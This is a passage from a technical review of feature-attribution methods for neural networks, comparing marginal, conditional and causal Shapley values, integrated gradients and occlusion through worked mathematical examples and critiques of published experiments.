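The weak assumption affects which inputs count as causes, as an example from Chockler and Halpern shows. It has three on-off variables, all of them on. B causes A, which always copies it, and C is on if at least one of A and B is on. Switching A off by hand leaves C on, because B is still on. Switching B off also switches A off, so C goes off. In their theory, B alone is then the cause of C. If A and B merely shared a cause, we would have to switch off both to switch off C, and both would be part of its cause. A test that edits A and B separately can't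 distinguish these two situations.

### Estimating the effect from means and covariances

The obvious way to compute the average is to set x_i = α in every training image, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this is slow, which is fair, and that the estimate varies too much when there are many inputs. The second objection seems weaker, because the standard error of an average over n images is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √n, however many pixels each image has. For outputs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 randomly chosen images, the standard error is at most 0.005.

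Their alternative approximates the network near the average input by a curve with slopes and curvatures, a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^T (x - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu)^T H (x - \mu)$$

Here μ holds the means of the inputs after the intervention, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of f at μ. When we average over the inputs, the middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean average zero. What remains is

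$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{Tr}(H \Sigma)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs after the intervention and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. By Corollary 2.1, the means and covariances of the other inputs come straight from the training data. The input we set has mean α and no longer varies, so its row and column in Σ become zero. All other covariances stay, and this is where the method takes account of hidden common causes.

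For x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ = a, the means are (a, 0, 0) and f(μ) is 0. The only non-zero entries of H are the two for the pair x₂ and x₃, and both equal a. The trace is 2 × 0.9a, and half of it is 0.9a. This is exact because the function is quadratic in x₂ and x₃ once x₁ is fixed. For x₁x₂²x₃² the same formula gives 0, while the true average is a(1 + 2 × 0.9²) = 2.62a.

ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, cause another problem. A network built entirely from them is piecewise linear, so H is zero almost everywhere and the covariances drop out. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues used ReLU units in the network they trained on measurements of iris flowers. An output layer that turns scores into probabilities would restore some curvature.

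For large inputs, measuring how f bends along the main directions in which the inputs vary avoids the need to compute H. On a network with four hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per computation instead of 3.04, and the results agreed almost perfectly with the exact curvature term. That comparison tests only the calculation of the curvature term, not how close the Taylor approximation comes to the true average.

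### The level in the reservoir and the number in the file

The weak assumption fails for data such as the reservoir's water levels. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling is still correct for such data if the goal is to find what a model's output depends on.

Their argument starts from a graph in which a hidden cause Z affects three features. Without an intervention, the probability of a combination of values is p(z) p(x₁ | z) p(x₂, x₃ | z). Setting X₁ removes the factor p(x₁ | z). We then sum over the hidden Z:

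$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{x_2, x_3} f(x_1, x_2, x_3) \sum_z p(z)\, p(x_2, x_3 \mid z) = \sum_{x_2, x_3} f(x_1, x_2, x_3)\, p(x_2, x_3)$$

This is an instance of Pearl's backdoor formula. A backdoor path begins with an arrow into the variable we set. Here the backdoor paths are X₁ ← Z → X₂ → f and its counterpart through X₃. We can remove the influence of such paths by averaging over variables that block them, here X₂ and X₃. If we had observed X₁ instead of setting it, p(z | x₁) would replace p(z), and the hidden cause would still influence the result.

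The backdoor formula fails if X₁ causes X₂, because it does not allow us to average over effects of X₁. Janzing and colleagues solve this by distinguishing a feature in the world from the number plugged into the program. In the reservoir example, today's level influences tomorrow's level, and each level determines its own number, but neither number affects the other. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, with 1 for a high level. If someone fills the reservoir today, the average output is 0.82. But if someone instead types a 1 into today's field in the file, tomorrow's number is still 1 only half the time, so the average output is 0.5.

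With this separation, the weak assumption holds for the numbers whatever the causal relations between the things they describe. The result extends to any set S of inputs that someone sets together:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where the remaining inputs X_S̄ come jointly from the data. The exception is again a network that receives its own earlier outputs as inputs.

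Janzing and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Quantitative Input Influence and apply it to SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular. SHAP's inventors defined the scores with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as a convenient approximation. According to Janzing and colleagues, marginal sampling was correct, and researchers who tried to improve the approximation with better conditional estimates made it worse.

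Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. Setting pixel 1 and then drawing pixel 2 conditionally is like adding an arrow from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and doing the reverse is like adding the opposite arrow. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional Shapley value equals the average of the scores under these two contradictory graphs, and concludes that using it mistakes correlation for causation. But these scores are also the contributions under the two orders in which the pixels can be revealed, and a Shapley value averages over those orders by definition. Someone who uses the scores to measure how much information pixel 1 gives about the output isn't claiming that either arrow exists. The argument is convincing against reading conditional scores as effects, but less so against using them to measure information.

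### Should causes in the world count?

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) accept the do-notation but reject the separation between features in the world and the numbers given to the model. They intervene on the features in the world and let the effects reach the other features before the model runs. They object that marginal sampling ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features.

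They compare four causal graphs for two features whose statistics are the same in every graph. Both features have mean zero, and the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. The model is f = βx₂, so it ignores X₁. In the chain, X₁ causes X₂, as the season affects the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals. In the fork, X₂ causes X₁, so X₂ is the season and X₁ the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy. In the confounder graph, a hidden genetic predisposition causes both obesity (X₁) and sleep apnoea (X₂). In the cycle, obesity and sleep apnoea each worsen the other. In the last two graphs, the model predicts hours of sleep.

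The score of X₁ needs four values of v(S), the average output when someone has set the features in S. With nothing set it is 0. With X₂ set, or with both set, it is βx₂. With only X₁ set, it is β times the average of X₂ after setting X₁. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \beta\, \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid do(X_1 = x_1)], \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \phi_1$$

so everything depends on whether setting X₁ moves X₂.

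| Graph | Average of X₂ after setting X₁ in the world | Marginal score of X₁ | Conditional score of X₁ | Causal score of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X₁ → X₂ | αx₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| Fork, X₁ ← X₂ | 0 | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Confounder, X₁ ← Z → X₂ | 0 | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Cycle, X₁ ⇄ X₂ | αx₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

Marginal and conditional scores are the same in all four rows, because neither method uses the graph. The causal scores agree with the marginal ones in the fork and the confounder graph. In the fork, they agree only because the model ignores X₁. If the model also used X₁, the scores would differ, because setting X₂ moves X₁. The agreement in the confounder graph follows from a general result proved by Heskes and colleagues: if hidden common causes account for all the dependence between features, causal and marginal Shapley values are identical for any model and any number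 of features. The two camps therefore compute the same scores for pixels in a finished image, even though they disagree about principles.

The proof requires drawing the replaced features jointly, but the pseudocode in the supplement has a comment that confounded features can be drawn independently. Independent draws would give 0 instead of 0.9a for x₁x₂x₃.

Here is an example of the chain with invented numbers. Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 15 °C, and X₁ is the normal temperature for the date, relative to the same average. The temperature is 13 °C on both a winter day that would normally have 4 °C and an autumn day that would normally have 17 °C, so the model predicts 200 rentals below average for each. Marginal sampling assigns all of this to temperature on both days. The causal scores for the winter day are −550 for the season and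 +350 for the temperature, which is positive because the day is warm for winter. For the autumn day, they are +100 for the season and −300 for the temperature.

Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances, and that the causal scores reflect this. But the −550 would mislead an engineer looking for a bug in the program, because the program ignores the input that receives it. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) instead reports direct and indirect effects separately. Changing the date from an average one to the winter day has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect, through temperature, of −1100. The two add up to the total effect in a linear model like this one, but they may not when inputs interact. For example, if X₂ always copies X₁ and the model is x₁x₂, moving X₁ from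 0 to 2 has a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 0 and a total effect of 4.

Causal scores also need information that the data can't provide, since all four graphs produce the same data. The scores can be sensitive to this information. Heskes and colleagues describe an asymmetric version that counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. They apply it to a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent on-off features is on. When the output is 1, each feature scores ¼. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal link of zero strength, changes the scores to 0 and ½. Their symmetric version isn't sensitive in this way.

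Even with a correct graph, the scores explain the model's prediction. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that causal Shapley values use the model, whereas the related do-Shapley method uses the real outcome. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) argues that both marginal and conditional scores ignore the causal structure behind the data. For the photograph of the car, switching to the real outcome would give every pixel a score of zero, because no pixel causes the object on the street to be a car.

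### A formula that always returns a number

Sarpong and Commey describe interventional scores as the natural choice for debugging if the features can be intervened on independently. Numbers in a file meet this condition, so the theory implies that if someone sets input x_i to α and leaves the others as the data supply them, the model's output will on average be E[f | do(x_i = α)]. We can conclude this without knowing the hidden causes.

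The propositions also require nothing of the model. In a medical study, an analyst who estimates the effect of a dose from patient records needs patients at each dose in every relevant age group, and can't complete the calculation without them. A network gives an output for any input, even a red pixel next to a blue one or a child with a driving licence, so the calculation can always be completed. The propositions hold whether the network treats a lone blue pixel as a speck of dirt or gives an arbitrary output for it.

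Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which better tools could at least partly fix. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whose position Sarpong and Commey summarize, consider it a reason to avoid interventional scores in risk management. The causal graph can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show how the network behaves where it had no training examples.

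## Mathematical examples: four ways the scores mislead

Off-support inputs affect the scores of some attribution methods more than those of others. The four examples below use small models with known formulas, so we can calculate every score by hand and compare it with what the model does.

### Inputs that the data never contain

Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, measured from the average so that both have mean zero. Suppose they are equal in every photograph. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ then give the same output for every photograph, and no test on real photographs can tell them apart. For a linear model with weights β, the marginal Shapley value is

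$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

so at the input (1, 1) the marginal scores are simply the weights.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 10x₁ − 8x₂ | 2 | 10 | 10 and −8 | 1 and 1 |

Conditional sampling gives the same scores for all three models. If one pixel is 1, the other must be 1 too, so revealing the first pixel raises the average output from 0 to 2, and revealing the second doesn't change it. Each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so its average score is 1.

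Marginal sampling evaluates the models at off-support inputs such as (1, 0), where their outputs differ. The −8 correctly describes the program, because brightening the second pixel alone would lower the third model's output. But it would mislead someone who took it to mean that a bright second pixel is evidence against a car in photographs, where the second pixel is never bright alone.

The gradient, integrated gradients from (0, 0) and occlusion with an average grey all agree with marginal sampling here. The path for integrated gradients contains only images with matching pixels, so staying on the support doesn't prevent misleading scores. Removing both pixels together avoids this problem, because the output then falls by 2 in every model.

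Every model of the form cx₁ + (2 − c)x₂ fits the photographs equally well, so the training procedure determines which one we get. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, gives the weights (1, 1). Lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of their absolute values, penalizes (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally. Plain gradient descent gives both weights identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

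In an example from *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021), x₂ is always 1 − x₁, so the model x₁ + x₂ always outputs 1. Each feature still gets an average absolute score of 0.122, because the paper's method replaces removed features without regard to the others. The model x₁ − x₂, whose output varies between −1 and 1, gives the same two scores. The method also scores sets of features, and here the models differ, with the pair scoring 0 for the constant model and 0.098 for the varying one.

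### Nine pixels when one would be enough

Suppose a 3 × 3 patch of pixels shows a car's tail light, and the model needs only one of the nine to be lit:

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9)$$

All nine pixels are 1, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. The sum is 9, and the output doesn't change until the sum falls below 1, so the gradient is 0 for every pixel. Removing up to eight pixels leaves the output at 1, while removing all nine lowers it to 0. Someone who looked only at a gradient map or at single-pixel occlusion would conclude that the model ignores the tail light.

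Shapley values with a black baseline avoid this error. Whichever pixel is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other eight add nothing. Each pixel comes first in a ninth of the orders, so each scores 1/9. Integrated gradients give the same scores. On the route from the black image the sum is 9t, so the slope with respect to each pixel is 1 until t = 1/9 and 0 afterwards. The whole score therefore comes from images in which the tail light is almost black.

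Occlusion scores depend on the size and position of the patch. A 2 × 2 patch scores 0 wherever we put it. A 3 × 3 patch scores 1 in exactly one position and 0 if we shift it by a single pixel. A 5 × 5 patch scores 1 in nine positions. Conditional sampling, which refills the patch with values likely given the surroundings, makes the scores more misleading if the tail light extends beyond the nine pixels the model reads. It will restore the light, and the patch will score about 0.

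The Shapley value of 1/9 is ambiguous too. The function max(0, x₁ + … + x₉ − 8) is nonzero only when all nine pixels are present. Removing any one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each single removal scores 1. Each pixel's Shapley value is again 1/9, because the output now rises only when the last pixel is revealed, and each pixel is equally likely to be last. A reader who sees nine scores of 1/9 can't tell whether any one pixel is enough or all nine are necessary.

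*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves a related result for conditional Shapley values when features are correlated. These values divide the effect of each combination of features equally among its members. They therefore can't be used to distinguish synergy, where features have an effect only in combination, from redundancy, where features repeat each other's information.

### Credit for a pixel the model ignores

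Now let the model be f = x₂. Both pixels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). Marginal sampling gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Conditional Shapley values need four averages:

$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 0.9, \quad v(\{2\}) = 1, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by 0.9, because a bright first pixel is evidence of a bright second one. Revealing it after x₂ adds nothing. The score for x₁ is the average of these two contributions, 0.45, so it gets nearly half of the credit even though the model never uses it. x₂ gets the remaining 0.55.

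For any linear model of two such features with correlation ρ, Rozenfeld gives a formula that we can rearrange as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2)\,x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1\,(x_1 - \rho x_2)$$

The first term is half of what x₁ adds when the method reveals it first, and the second is half of what it adds when the method reveals it second. If the model doesn't use x₁, then β₁ is 0 and only the leak, ½ρβ₂x₁, remains. With ρ = 1 and the input (1, 1), the formula becomes (β₁ + β₂)/2, which is why x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ had the same conditional scores.

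In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the leak is as large as possible. Two on-off features are always equal and are on half of the time, and the model outputs x₁. When both features are on, the conditional scores are ¼ for x₁ and ¼ for x₂, while the marginal scores are ½ and 0. The conditional scores still satisfy the dummy axiom, one of the properties that define Shapley values, by which a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the function v, and learning x₂ changes v even though the model f does not depend on x₂.

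The same thing happens in models trained on real data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) used Lasso regression to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the measurements, but conditional sampling gave all seven non-zero scores. The paper also found that the scores depend heavily on how we estimate the conditional averages. The simplest estimate averages the output over patients who match exactly on the known features. If we add a tiny amount of random noise to the data, any single feature uniquely identifies the patient, and all ten features get identical scores, whatever the model is.

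The leak occurs only if the method removes several features at once. If we remove one pixel at a time and refill it conditionally, x₁ correctly scores 0, because x₂ is still there. But x₂, the only pixel the model reads, scores just 0.1, because x₁ still predicts it.

Enouen and Liu propose that before trusting Shapley values, we train a model that adds up one separate function per feature and check whether it is as accurate as the original. The model f = x₂ trivially passes this check, yet its scores leak. This is consistent with their theorems, which show that when features are correlated, some additive models still contain the statistical interactions that make conditional Shapley values fail.

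### A pixel that cancels the light

A model can also need a pixel that tells us nothing about the label by itself. Let the label S be how red a car's paint is, and let D be the reddening caused by evening light, which is independent of the paint. One pixel shows the door, so X₁ = S + D. Another shows a white wall beside the car, so X₂ = D. For a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, the average squared error is

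$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S - w_1 X_1 - w_2 X_2)^2\big] = (1 - w_1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S) + (w_1 + w_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)$$

Both terms are zero only for w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model is therefore X₁ − X₂, which recovers S exactly but gives the wall pixel as large a weight as the door pixel. A feature like X₂ is called a suppressor because it carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used an example of this kind to warn neuroscientists against reading a model's weights as a map of where the brain processes a stimulus.

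The causal graph is S → X₁ ← D → X₂. The light D is a hidden common cause of the two pixels and has no influence on the label. X₁ is a collider, so it blocks the path between S and X₂, and the wall alone gives no information about the paint. Once we know X₁, the path opens, and we can use the wall to work out how much of the door's redness comes from the light.

The cancellation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the wall pixel has its own noise with the same variance as S, and the light has nine times that variance. The best weights are then about 0.53 for the door and −0.47 for the wall, so the wall's weight is still nearly as large in magnitude as the door's.

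A car with average paint in strong evening light has S = 0 and D = 2. The input is (2, 2), and the model X₁ − X₂ correctly outputs 0. The marginal scores are 2 for the door and −2 for the wall. The conditional scores are smaller but not zero. If S and D are both normal with variance 1, the best guess for S is 1 given only X₁ = 2, and 0 given only X₂ = 2, so the conditional scores are ½ for the door and −½ for the wall.

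The wall's non-zero score correctly reflects that the model uses the wall, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the wall carries information about the paint. We could give the wall a score of 0 by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. Haufe and colleagues proposed a transformation of this kind for linear models. But covariance would give the unused pixel in the f = x₂ example a score of 0.9, twice its conditional Shapley value.

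### Which error to accept

The table below compares six methods. In the linear examples, replacing a removed pixel with 0 gives the same scores as marginal sampling, because all means are 0. The conditional scores for the tail light are calculated assuming that its nine pixels are all on in half of the photographs and all off in the rest.

| Method | 10x₁ − 8x₂ at (1, 1), pixels always equal | Tail light, each of nine pixels | f = x₂ at (1, 1), correlation 0.9 | Suppressor, x₁ − x₂ at (2, 2) |
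|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 and −8 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 10 and −8 | 1/9 | 0 and 1 | 2 and −2 |
| Removing one pixel, replaced with 0 | 10 and −8 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 2 and −2 |
| Removing one pixel, conditional | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and −1 |
| Shapley value, replaced with 0 | 10 and −8 | 1/9 | 0 and 1 | 2 and −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 1 and 1 | 1/18 | 0.45 and 0.55 | ½ and −½ |

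Every method has at least one column that could easily mislead a reader, and researchers disagree about which errors are worse. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend conditional sampling. They argue that features in real data are rarely independent, and that when only some features are known, the conditional average is the best guess at the model's output in terms of squared error. They warn that ignoring the dependence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

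Aas and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three equally correlated features and a linear model. KernelSHAP, which uses marginal sampling, worked well for independent features, but every conditional method was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Accuracy here means closeness to the conditional Shapley values, which they define as the true ones, so marginal sampling had little chance of doing better.

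For example, take x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between the two pixels and the input (1, 0). Marginal sampling gives the second pixel a score of 0, because its brightness is average. Conditional sampling gives it −0.45, because we would expect a brightness of 0.9 next to a bright pixel, and 0 is darker than that. The simulation can't show whether the difference is an error of marginal sampling, as Aas and colleagues would say, or of conditional sampling, as Janzing and colleagues would say for the causal reasons given earlier.

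Frye and colleagues also favour conditional sampling. Enouen and Liu credit them with drawing attention to the problem of off-support inputs, and add that marginal scores overemphasize the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. The scores of 10 and −8 are a good example, because the data never determined these weights.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the leak more serious. If a law forbids a lender to use a certain feature, conditional scores could make the lender look guilty even though its model doesn't use it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes JBshap, a Shapley value that also takes the probability of the inputs into account and can therefore fail Sundararajan and Najmi's version of the dummy axiom. The paper offers a weaker version, which requires a score of 0 only if neither the model's output nor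 the probability of the input depends on the feature. By that standard, the conditional score of 0.45 for the unused pixel would also be acceptable, because the pixel's value affects how probable the input is, but this may not be a good standard for a lender's defence.

Sundararajan and Najmi also complain that conditional scores aren't linear, because the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores. In their example, a feature y scores 22.5 for the model y² and 0 for the model x, but only 13.25 for y² + x. This complaint seems weaker, because the first two numbers come from treating each model as if it had a single feature. If we include both features every time, y scores 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. So the example shows that conditional scores depend on which features we include.

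One of the main objections to conditional sampling in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) is that adding an exact copy of a feature to the data can change the scores. Suppose the model is x_A x_B, where the two features are independent with mean zero, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. Each scores ½. If we add a feature C that always equals x_B, the conditional score of A rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The model and its outputs are the same, but A now looks four times as important as B. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results just because one included a redundant column.

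Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of sampling a catch-22. Conditional sampling requires modelling up to 2^d distributions for d features. Aas and colleagues tested their methods on three and ten features, far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a photograph, and their most flexible estimate worked well only when it conditioned on a few features at a time. Marginal sampling avoids this work but depends on how the model extrapolates. If a dataset contains x₁, x₂ and their product as a third feature, nearly every marginal replacement of the third feature will differ from the product of the other two.

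Extrapolation can also help dishonest developers hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. The example of the identical pixels can be adapted to show a simple version of this. If x₁ is a protected feature and x₂ is a perfect copy of it, a developer can replace 2x₁ with 2x₂. All decisions stay the same, but the marginal score of the protected feature falls from 2 to 0. Conditional sampling would still give it a score of 1.

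Supporters of either kind of score can appeal to fairness. Conditional scores can make a lender appear to use a feature that its model ignores, while marginal scores can make a lender appear not to use a feature when its model relies on a perfect substitute. Kumar and colleagues cite the information-theoretic view that indirect influence deserves credit, because crediting it helps to expose practices such as redlining, where lenders use neighbourhood as a substitute for race.

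Opponents of conditional sampling disagree about what to compare an input with. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline chosen to suit the question. For a rejected loan, for example, the baseline could have the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. Janzing and colleagues average over the data instead. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or 2, x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases, and x₂ is 2 in 10%. For the model x₁ + x₂ and the input (2, 2), averaging gives x₁ a score of 0.1 and x₂ a score of 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi object that features with equal values and equal roles should score the same. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unusual value does more to explain why the output is above average, which seems right if that is the question.

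Chen and colleagues choose between marginal and conditional sampling according to purpose, which is a reasonable answer to most of these disagreements. It doesn't help with the identical pixels. Marginal scores of 10 and −8 are true to the model, but retraining could produce scores of 1 and 1, and someone who saw only the first pair would not suspect this.

### A theorem about rankings

A 2026 preprint turns this last problem into a theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value across many inputs. They define three properties:

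- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem states that no ranking has all three properties if the models satisfy the Rashomon property. This means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. The proof is short, and we can follow it with the identical pixels and the models 2x₁ and 2x₂:

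1. A complete ranking must put one pixel on top, say x₁.
2. A stable ranking must then put x₁ on top for both models.
3. But the model 2x₂ gives x₂ the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put x₂ on top for that model, which is a contradiction.

Allowing ties removes the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging their scores and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. For 2x₁ and 2x₂, the average of the marginal scores (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which is also the conditional score for either model. This average is a sensible summary of what the data support, but it no longer explains the one model that a bank has deployed.

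Correlation isn't part of the theorem. Caraker and colleagues introduce it when they argue that the Rashomon property holds in practice. They assume that swapping the two features leaves the data statistically unchanged, and that the training procedure is random and treats both features alike. Each order then occurs half of the time, apart from exact ties, which they rule out with an argument they call informal. But this reasoning would also apply to independent features with exactly equal effects. Correlation seems to matter mainly because it lets the order flip even when the effects are somewhat unequal.

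Caraker and colleagues trained models on simulated data with two correlated features and varied the difference between the features' true effects. At a correlation of 0.7, a difference of about 0.15, or 15%, was enough for a stable order. At 0.9, the difference had to be about 0.9, which they describe as nearly a factor of two. At 0.95, even a difference of 1 was not enough.

The figure for 0.9 is doubtful, because the preprint contains two tables for this correlation that contradict each other. They report flip rates, meaning how often two trained models disagree about the order:

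| Difference between the true effects, correlation 0.9 | Flip rate in the first table | Flip rate in the finer second table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In the second table, a difference of 0.2 is enough. That table uses 20 models per setting, and the rates in the first table are also consistent with 20 models. If so, a flip rate of 48% means that 13 models ranked the features one way and 7 the other, while 0% means that all 20 agreed. Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the two simulations probably differed in some other way. Until someone resolves this, it is safest to assume only that the necessary difference grows with the correlation, by an unknown amount.

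Caraker and colleagues also extend the theorem to conditional Shapley values, for features with equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. They conclude that switching to conditional sampling doesn't avoid the problem. Their experiments don't test this claim directly, because they used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which they acknowledge doesn't exactly implement conditional scores.

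Rozenfeld's formula suggests that conditional sampling helps, although it doesn't make the ranking stable. Take two models, one that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.99. Marginal sampling gives the unused feature a score of 0 in each model, so the scores reverse completely when the ranking flips. With conditional sampling, the typical size of the scores (their standard deviation) is 0.515 for the feature the model uses and 0.495 for the other. The ranking still flips between the two models, but the scores barely change.

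Caraker and colleagues checked many of these results with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They report 305 verified theorems and lemmas, 80 of which have proofs of five or more steps, and they have published the code. The checking exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property and is easy to verify by hand.

Lean can only confirm that conclusions follow from assumptions. The assumptions about boosted trees, models built from many small decision trees, imply that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature gets 5.26 times the score of its partner. In the experiments, trees with a single split used the favoured feature only 1.99 times as often as its partner, and trees of depth 3 only 1.30 times as often. Caraker and colleagues recommend treating such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

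Their claim about Lasso regression is wrong as a general statement. They say that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, so that the ratio of the scores is infinite at any correlation above zero. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Lasso minimizes half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. With unlimited data, λ below 1 + ρ and ρ below 1, the only solution is

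$$w_1 = w_2 = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{1 + \rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.15, both features keep a weight of 0.9, and the ratio is 1.

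## Experiments where the right answer was built in

With a formula such as x₁ − x₂, we can work out every score by hand. Nobody can do this for a large trained network, so some researchers build the answer into the data instead. They write a program that generates the inputs and labels, so they know which features carry information about the label and which only share a hidden cause with those that do. They train a model on this data, run attribution methods on the model and compare the scores with what they know about the features. The program determines what the data contain, but not what the network learns from them.

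### Three copies of one clue

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their causal scores on sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. They drew the first three numbers from a normal distribution centred on 1 for class 1 and on −1 for class 0, and the rest from noise centred on 0. The class is the common cause of the first three numbers, which makes them redundant. Even if the reported spread of 0.2 is a variance rather than a standard deviation, the sign of any one of the three gives the right class 98.7% of the time.

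A recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time, learned to predict the class with 98.94% accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then replaced one number at a time with noise centred on 0 and counted how many predictions changed across a million sequences.

| Position in the sequence | Causal score | Integrated gradients | Average test error after replacement | Changed predictions per million |
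|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01068 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.01072 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01059 | 0 |

The error without any replacement was also 0.01059. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the network never used the third number. They blame the score of 0.2 on strong correlations between the inputs, which they say bias integrated gradients.

I don't think this follows. If a network ignores an input, its slope for that input is zero everywhere, so integrated gradients give the input a score of 0. Numerical error aside, a score of 0.2 means that the output responded to the third number somewhere on the path from the baseline. Correlations in the data can affect the method only through what the network learned, because the method uses only the network, the input and the baseline.

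A network can use an input even if replacing that input changes almost no predictions. Suppose a network's output is σ(5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the network predicts class 1 if the output is above ½. For the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, replacing x₁ changes about 25 predictions in a million, and replacing x₂ or x₃ changes practically none. The network uses all three inputs, but when one is replaced, the other two are copies of it and keep the output on the same side of ½. Replacing the inputs in pairs would be a better test.

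The counts don't fit the causal scores very well either. Replacing the first number changed about 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second, but the second has the higher causal score. Integrated gradients scored the first number higher, which matches the counts. The third number's causal score of 0 could really be negative, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed only positive contributions.

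The error column is also puzzling, because nine changed predictions in a million can raise the error rate by at most 0.000009, but the reported rise is 0.00013. Either the column measures something other than the share of wrong predictions, or it comes from different sequences.

### A distractor in two corners

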